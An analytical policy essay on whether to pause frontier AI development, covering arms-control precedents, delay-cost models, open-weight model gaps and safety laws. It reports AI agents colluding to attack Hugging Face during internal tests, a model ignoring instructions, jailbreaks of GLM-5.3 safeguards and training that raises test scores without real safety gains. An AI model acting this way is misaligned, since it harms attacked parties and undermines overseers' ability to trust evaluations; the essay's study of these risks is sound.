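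The Biological Weapons Convention went further by banning the weapons themselves. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its programme under civilian cover until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme had existed in 1992.

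Sceptics consider this the most damaging of the five cases, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge banned weapons programme for almost two decades. But the United States, which had stopped its own programme, did not lose the Cold War as a result. It could safely give up one kind of weapon because it had another that deterred an attack. A country could safely give up advanced AI only if its existing weapons would still deter a rival that had it.

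### Where AI differs

None of these cases involved anything like AI's commercial value, so it is true in a narrow sense that nobody has halted something so valuable. But this is weaker evidence against a pause than it seems, because states did give up weapons and tests that their generals wanted, and Grace's examples include technologies that could have saved many lives. They mostly gave up things they could replace, for example with underground tests or safer experiments. This favours an agreement that lets companies keep selling existing models and improving how they are used over one that switches everything off.

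The number of actors is more encouraging. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can train a frontier model, while thousands of laboratories can now edit genes. In this respect AI is closer to the test ban, which three governments negotiated. The number will stay small only while training needs enormous numbers of chips, and better methods keep reducing how many are needed.

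AI development is harder to detect than nuclear testing but easier to detect than biological weapons work. Satellites can spot a large data centre about as reliably as Cold War sensors could detect an atmospheric test, but research on better algorithms is as easy to hide as a weapons laboratory in a vaccine factory.

Timing also helped the test ban. The superpowers signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and after years of public anger about fallout. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and its main diplomatic results were a hotline and a series of talks. Without a stronger shared fear, the two governments have little reason to give up more than they already have. But waiting for a more frightening event is dangerous if, as supporters of a halt believe, the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

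## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Governments and companies have little reason to give up ground to a rival unless the extra time would make AI safer. On 3 September 2026, Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face (*Pause AI Development NOW*, 2026). Patel replied "Pause to do what?", objecting to the conclusion Sanders drew from his description (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026).

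Patel wrote that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", but he would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement. Developers would use it to make sure the AI systems about to start the explosion were well monitored, "robustly aligned" and able to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause could be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would build up while it lasted.

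Waiting for that moment requires somebody to recognise it, but outsiders see little of what companies' internal models can do. If Christiano is right that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, the moment could come before governments had organised anything. His answer to Patel's question would be to protect algorithms and model weights from theft.

### What researchers could do with the time

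Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he distinguishes the ability to build more capable AI safely from the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous it will be. Extra time could improve either. A pause might therefore be useful even if it didn't make any model safer, for example if better tests showed that the next model was too dangerous to build.

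Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable because current models, unlike those of 2023, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. But Holden Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could "already learn a huge amount" by studying the models they had. Both can be partly right. Researchers could study how GPT-4 responded to training, but they could not use it to study how hundreds of agents organise an attack, because it could not have carried one out.

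Amodei's argument could also justify putting off a pause forever, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. The reason to pause earlier is that the danger grows too. And if existing models really do offer almost endless material to study, safety researchers would not soon run out of work during a pause.

### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

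The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the original version of Patel's argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She expected a pause to make safety research worse and progress more sudden, and to push work underground or into countries with looser rules.

She argued that research depends on feedback, because engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to see how it misbehaves, correct it and check again. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on and, in her view, mostly produced theories that turned out to be irrelevant or misleading.

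Belrose also thought a global pause was unlikely, and that the authority needed to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, she debated whether a temporary pause could serve as a stop-gap until governments agreed on stronger international rules, and replied that nobody was entitled to assume it would lead to them. In *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* (Bensinger, 2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI granted that a voluntary, temporary moratorium would not improve humanity's chances much on its own, but thought it "an obviously good idea" as a step in the right direction.

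No government has imposed a pause, so nobody has tested most of Belrose's predictions directly. Later events do bear on the assumptions behind them.

| What Belrose expected | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Researchers limited to GPT-4 would learn little about aligning stronger models | Mostly supported: collusion among agents on the scale seen in July appeared only in far stronger models |
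| Progress will be gradual unless a pause disrupts it | Doubtful: Amodei reports a drastic acceleration since the summer of 2026, without a general pause |
| Existing models would keep improving as computing got cheaper, even if training stopped | Supported: models now gain a lot from extra computing while they answer |
| Pauses would leave out hardware | Partly outdated: MIRI's draft treaty covers chips and Sanders proposed a data centre moratorium, but neither is in force |
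| Developers would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model | Untested, but plausible: GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and very different abilities |
| Safety research would need official approval and slow down | Untested, though OpenAI's own stop in September also halted evaluations of its best models |
| Work would move abroad or underground | Untested: the companies' stops lasted only weeks |
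| Lifting the pause would become a culture war | Untested, but majorities of both main US parties now think AI is developing too fast |

The second row matters most for her conclusion. She compared a pause with steady progress in small steps, in which well-tested models help researchers align slightly stronger ones. If AI systems that do research can produce sudden jumps on their own, continuing development would not provide those small steps either.

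### How an overhang builds up

A pause that forbids large training runs but not chipmaking can create an overhang. Chipmakers keep selling chips, data centres keep installing them, and researchers find better training methods in small experiments. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once, and the next model may be much stronger than any that people have studied.

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years, but only about 1.3 times as much after one. Developers have gained more by buying extra chips and improving their methods. If those gains continued at recent rates during a one-year ban on large training runs, developers would end the year with five times as much training compute and methods three times as efficient. The first run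 after the ban could then be equivalent to one 15 times larger than the last run before it.

Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress during that year, so the overhang would not make AI stronger than it would otherwise have been by that date. But developers would skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to notice problems while they were small. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps in capability like this.

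The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. MIRI's draft would restrict training, chips and research on training methods, which should prevent most of an overhang if governments could enforce the restrictions. Governments could also require developers to restart in small steps. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a gradual restart, because countries that never paused would be catching up and voters would want the pause to end quickly. Amodei's version of pacing largely avoids an overhang, because developers keep training throughout.

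### Lost ground and postponed benefits

Careful developers are the most likely to obey a pause, so careless ones could take the lead. Belrose also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to companies in countries that had not paused.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a company can limit this loss. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading developer stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. If rivals did not follow, it would resume training. The company would lose some time but keep its workforce and income. Irving concedes that such a promise is hard to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

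A pause also postpones any good that stronger models would do. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A pause would delay such cures less if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that slow clinical trials hold them back anyway.

Some people fear that after a pause, the benefits of AI would never come. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI's growth depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably start an "AI winter" that would be hard to reverse. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that development would not restart for a very long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

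Grace's own earlier example of strep A vaccines, whose trials US regulators blocked for about three decades, makes this less certain. AI has far richer supporters than those vaccines did, so a permanent stop is less likely, but a pause could easily continue after the reason for it has gone.

If a pause comes too early and nothing visibly improves, people may also conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. A similar worry appears in a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, in a line that Patel (2026) uses as the subtitle of *AI researchers debate what we should do next*: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

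### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation brings these costs together. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and p₁ the probability if they wait T years. Let L be what a catastrophe would destroy and c the cost of each year of waiting. The delay is worthwhile if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > T × c

If L is 100 and c is 1, the loss from a year's delay is 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. The two cases below have the same starting risk and a two-year delay.

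| | Safety research works quickly | Safety research works slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a delay | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after two years | 5% | 9% |
| Gain from lower risk | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of waiting | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | Wait | Go ahead |

The result depends on the speed of safety research because nothing else differs. Two years of work would have to remove a fifth of the risk for the gains to equal the losses.

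When the starting risk is very low or very high, it determines whether waiting two years is worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, waiting is never worthwhile, because even removing the danger entirely gains only 1 percentage point. If it is 50%, Christiano's rough estimate for development at full speed, two years of research would have to remove only a twenty-fifth of the risk to justify the wait.

The same calculation can include Patel's objection. Suppose safety research halves the 10% risk, but the overhang and the ground lost by careful developers add back 4 percentage points. The risk then falls only from 10% to 9%, which is too small a reduction to justify the delay. If a pause adds more risk than the research removes, as Patel believes one now would, it would be harmful even if the delay did no other harm.

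The yearly cost is also open to dispute. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. If AI would have saved all of them, and a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, then c is about 0.75% of L. For someone who also counts the people who would be born over future centuries, L is far larger, so almost any fall in risk would justify a delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be "a rational gamble for humanity", and that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

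### Bostrom's model of the best delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a much more detailed version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%.

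This number depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic version, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the starting risk, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety research. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g).

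For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is about 2.68, its natural logarithm is 0.99, and the best delay is about 9.4 years. If the expression is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The next table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
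|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if research is fast, and if it is slow, people die during the wait while safety improves little.

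The basic version probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, which is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. With the actual rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, it is still best not to wait.

In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a complete system to study. The risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. If such a system existed today with a risk of 20%, the best pause would last 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends. The result therefore largely reflects his assumption about how long that progress will last.

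Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should move quickly until they have the capability, then pause before deploying it widely. Patel agrees about the timing. But this advice assumes that people can safely keep a superintelligence in a laboratory while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so a pause just before deployment would have come too late to prevent the attack.

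Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive kind of pause is for the leading company to use up some of its lead on safety. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. However, he notes that leads are currently a few months, while many of the delays in his table last years. Longer pauses would need governments and would bring the dangers he lists, including secret military projects and a moratorium that never ends.

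Critics object mainly that the model counts only people already alive. If extinction would also prevent all future generations, deaths during a delay are a much weaker reason not to delay. Bostrom's own 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying technology found that very long delays could be best if future generations count. Replying to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was "the correct stance". He limited that paper to existing people and left future generations for later work.

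### How quickly safety research lowers the risk

Bostrom chose his rates of safety progress to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured the actual rate. The best evidence concerns whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. If it does not, developers have to find and fix each problem separately, and they achieve much less in an extra year. Belrose, replying to comments on her essay, expected language models to "generalize pretty well to unseen domains". Another reader replied that researchers could not use their tools to distinguish a model that behaved well everywhere from one that behaved well only in familiar settings.

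Experiments on older Claude models gave Belrose some support. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about how Claude should act and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

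Training the model directly on cases like the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If a pause ends when models pass a safety test, developers could reach the required score without making their models much safer. Outside evaluators would need tests that developers had not trained on.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because some kinds of training can generalize well even if most do not. Together they suggest that researchers can make progress but cannot yet predict which methods will work. They do not show how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

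According to Patel, Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but not to solve the problem of superintelligence. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe people are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

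Amodei's speed limit would gain less time than either he or Lifland wants. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians have wide margins of error, but they are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, so he would need longer waits or additional limits.

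Extra time has produced clear results on narrow tasks. OpenAI, for example, used its September stop to fix flaws in the environments meant to contain its agents. Engineers can check whether they have fixed such a flaw by trying the attack again, but they have no equally direct way to check whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

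## What open-weight models change

Nobody can pause a model that people have already downloaded. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August and cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in The Decoder, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Anyone who tests such a model before release has to consider what people could do with it years later, when they will have better software for running it.

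### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. This test is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

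The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are. Its April evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a gap of roughly six months.

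On tests of hacking ability, open-weight models have trailed closed models by several months. In July, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was about six to seven months behind, though some of the scores came from only a few tests.

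| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
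| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models is smallest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows until the next one, so the October figure does not mean that open models fell further behind over the summer. GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The same comparison in late August, when Z.ai published the weights, would therefore have given a gap of about four to six months.

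The gap in general ability between open and closed models is probably larger than the lowest estimates. Epoch AI suggests that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 100% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Closed developers also have stronger unreleased models.

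The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Moonshot AI's July model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, "but the months are denser now".

### A pause that binds only closed developers

If every closed developer stopped improving its models while open developers kept their pace, open models that were g months behind would catch up in g months, because they would only have to repeat the progress the closed developers made in the g months before the pause. With a six-month gap, a one-year pause would end with open models six months ahead of the closed ones.

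If open developers progress at only a fraction k of their earlier pace, they need g/k months to catch up:

| Pace during the pause | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

Open-weight development might slow down because many open-weight models learn from closed models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the American frontier models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results,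 that the company "is very good at what they do".

Even if the committee is right, a pause in training would not immediately stop distillation. The closed companies would presumably keep selling their existing models, and open developers could keep learning from them until they caught up. Suppose open developers are six months behind and half of their progress comes from distillation. They would catch up after six months, then continue at half speed, and end a one-year pause three months ahead. If the closed companies managed to block distillation from the first day, open developers would not catch up until the end of the year. A one-sided pause would therefore work better if the companies also protected their models' outputs.

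A shortage of chips could also slow open developers, since the strongest are Chinese. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But catching up takes much less computing than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 147 for xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 as much training compute. A lack of chips, like the loss of models to learn from, would probably do more to stop open developers from passing the paused frontier than from reaching it.

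Such a pause would be one-sided mainly because China had not joined. Z.ai and Moonshot are companies with staff and data centres, and the Chinese government could restrict their training much as the US government could restrict OpenAI's. A limit on training compute applies whether or not a developer plans to publish the weights.

### How to measure the added risk

A gap in months does not show how much harm a release would do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

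1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already cause without open models, for example with closed models or a search engine.
3. Establish how well existing defences work against it.
4. Collect evidence of how much the open model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what is still uncertain.

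A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals can already write them and email filters block most of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most existing studies of misuse had left out some of the steps needed to assess this added, or marginal, risk. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for hacking at the time, but considerable for sexual images made without a person's consent, where defences were weak.

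When releases are frequent, the test can miss a large total increase in harm, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases raises some harm by 5%, each increase looks acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Assessors could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

The baseline in the second step should be what an attacker can actually get from closed models already on sale. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, so an open model with the same abilities can still add risk.

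### Tests before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers retrained the models as an attacker could, trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the retrained gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much.

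This design is better than counting how often a model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could achieve after removing the refusals. But gpt-oss was an easy case. The larger gpt-oss model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored 150. A developer whose open model is close to the frontier can't compare it with a stronger model that appears safe.

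Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on such text, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words), over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities.

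The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering is also untested on a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, and a larger model may work out some of what its developers removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge needed to find a security flaw is largely the knowledge needed to write good software.

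### What governments and attackers have found

Chinese developers' safeguards have improved, though from a low level. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 refused most such requests, even when testers used a trick. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

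Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so it has an interest in this result, although CAISI's less harsh findings on the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, point the same way. The figures matter less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since a determined attacker can remove the safeguards entirely. They mostly show how much effort a less skilled attacker would need.

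What the model can do once it complies with a request matters more. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack flaws in the Firefox browser after its developer, Mozilla, had published fixes but before the fixes had reached users. It succeeded against six versions, and each cost about $1,000.

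The best evidence on whether criminals use these abilities outside the laboratory comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and the centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

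The rise in attacks began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that the model caused it. Without open models, some of the attackers would have bought resold access to closed ones, but that access is less dependable because a company can cut it off when it notices. Open models therefore seem to have added some risk of hacking by late 2026, which updates the low estimate of 2024. So far there is evidence of more attacks, but not of catastrophic ones. For biology, the government tests measure how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether it would help anyone make a weapon.

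### What open weights make possible

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of closed models such as GPT-5.5, it had to use versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Outside researchers rarely have such access. With open weights, they can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one. During a pause, independent safety researchers could still study open models, whatever access companies allowed to their closed ones.

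Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. Cisco has since released open-weight models that look for security flaws, and Hugging Face's Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital, unlike a criminal group, cannot change its tactics within a week (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

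The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, but users would still have been vulnerable until the update arrived. A closed model can also help defenders before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. It says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a company has to choose those organisations, and closed models may refuse to help a defender it leaves out, as they did with Hugging Face in July.

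Open models also let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential records to an AI company, because it can run the model on its own machines. It can also adapt the model to its own work. These users may not need the strongest model, so limiting the open release of frontier models would affect them less than limiting all open models.

Open models are often cheaper too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers while costing 40% less. Prices may continue to fall as small models improve. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Lower prices would bring powerful AI to people with little money, including some likely to misuse it.

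Open weights reduce the power of the few companies that make closed models. When the White House forced Anthropic to restrict access to one of its most advanced models in June, the affected customers had no say. A business with its own copy of a model cannot lose it this way. But the House Homeland Security Committee sees a growing dependence on China. It found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and compared them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay to remove.

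The comparison is only partly fair. An American company can keep running its copy of GLM-5.3 whatever Z.ai does, but it would still depend on Z.ai for a better version. Only a few developers, nearly all of them Chinese, release open models close to the frontier, and they may stop. Alibaba has already kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed. Policy analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) said in July that Beijing might soon change its rules because of the security risks.

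### What governments and developers could do

Z.ai tried a short staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that security partners took part in the tests, and that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A delay of this kind does the public very little harm, but two weeks is not long for defenders to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users. A longer delay would help defenders more, but it would also leave smaller organisations without the model for longer, and a developer under commercial pressure may not accept it.

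Governments could also require worst-case testing like OpenAI's before any release. This would take time and money that a large company has and a university group might not, so a rule would have to exempt small models. Somebody would have to decide what test result is good enough to allow a release.

A government could also require websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, to remove versions that people have altered for crime, and require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips. Users would lose some privacy, and hosting sites would have to judge millions of uploads. These duties would make casual misuse harder but would do little to stop someone who already has the weights and runs them on private machines. The House committee also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

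Restrictions that apply only above a certain level of capability would not affect most open models. One version would allow developers to publish weights only after closed models of similar ability had been used for some time without serious harm. Independent researchers would lose access to the strongest models, and a few companies would keep control of them. The rule would also have to cover China to work. If only American developers obeyed it, Chinese models would fill the gap, and Americans who wanted a strong open model would have even more reason to use a Chinese one.

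Toner recommends building up society's defences, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. This restricts nobody, and it is the only option that helps against models people have already downloaded. For example, Mozilla and other software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Stronger defences require public money, and they leave a continuing risk from whatever defenders fail to anticipate.

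Defenders also need time. Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. GLM-5.3 scored only slightly lower on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, with 160 points to Mythos Preview's 165. A pause by closed developers alone would not have lengthened that period.

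## What voluntary commitments and disclosure laws have achieved

The United States already has roughly the light regulation that Trump and Sacks favour. No federal law requires companies to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, whether open-weight or closed, and the June order on Anthropic's models applied only to that company. Developers follow their own safety policies, a California disclosure law (New York's takes effect in January), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test of these arrangements.

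### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities its models might gain, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each ability and promises specific safeguards for any model that crosses it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

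Companies' safety frameworks influence what they do. OpenAI held Astra back for a few weeks in August because the model might have crossed a threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its promise to pause. Some companies were also slow to write a framework. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 and published its finished framework that August.

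*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., SaferAI, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework for each criterion would have scored only 52%. The study graded documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would have scored badly.

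### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 legally requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act largely copies this approach. The state legislature had also voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that left out that ban.

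| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same companies |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
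| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
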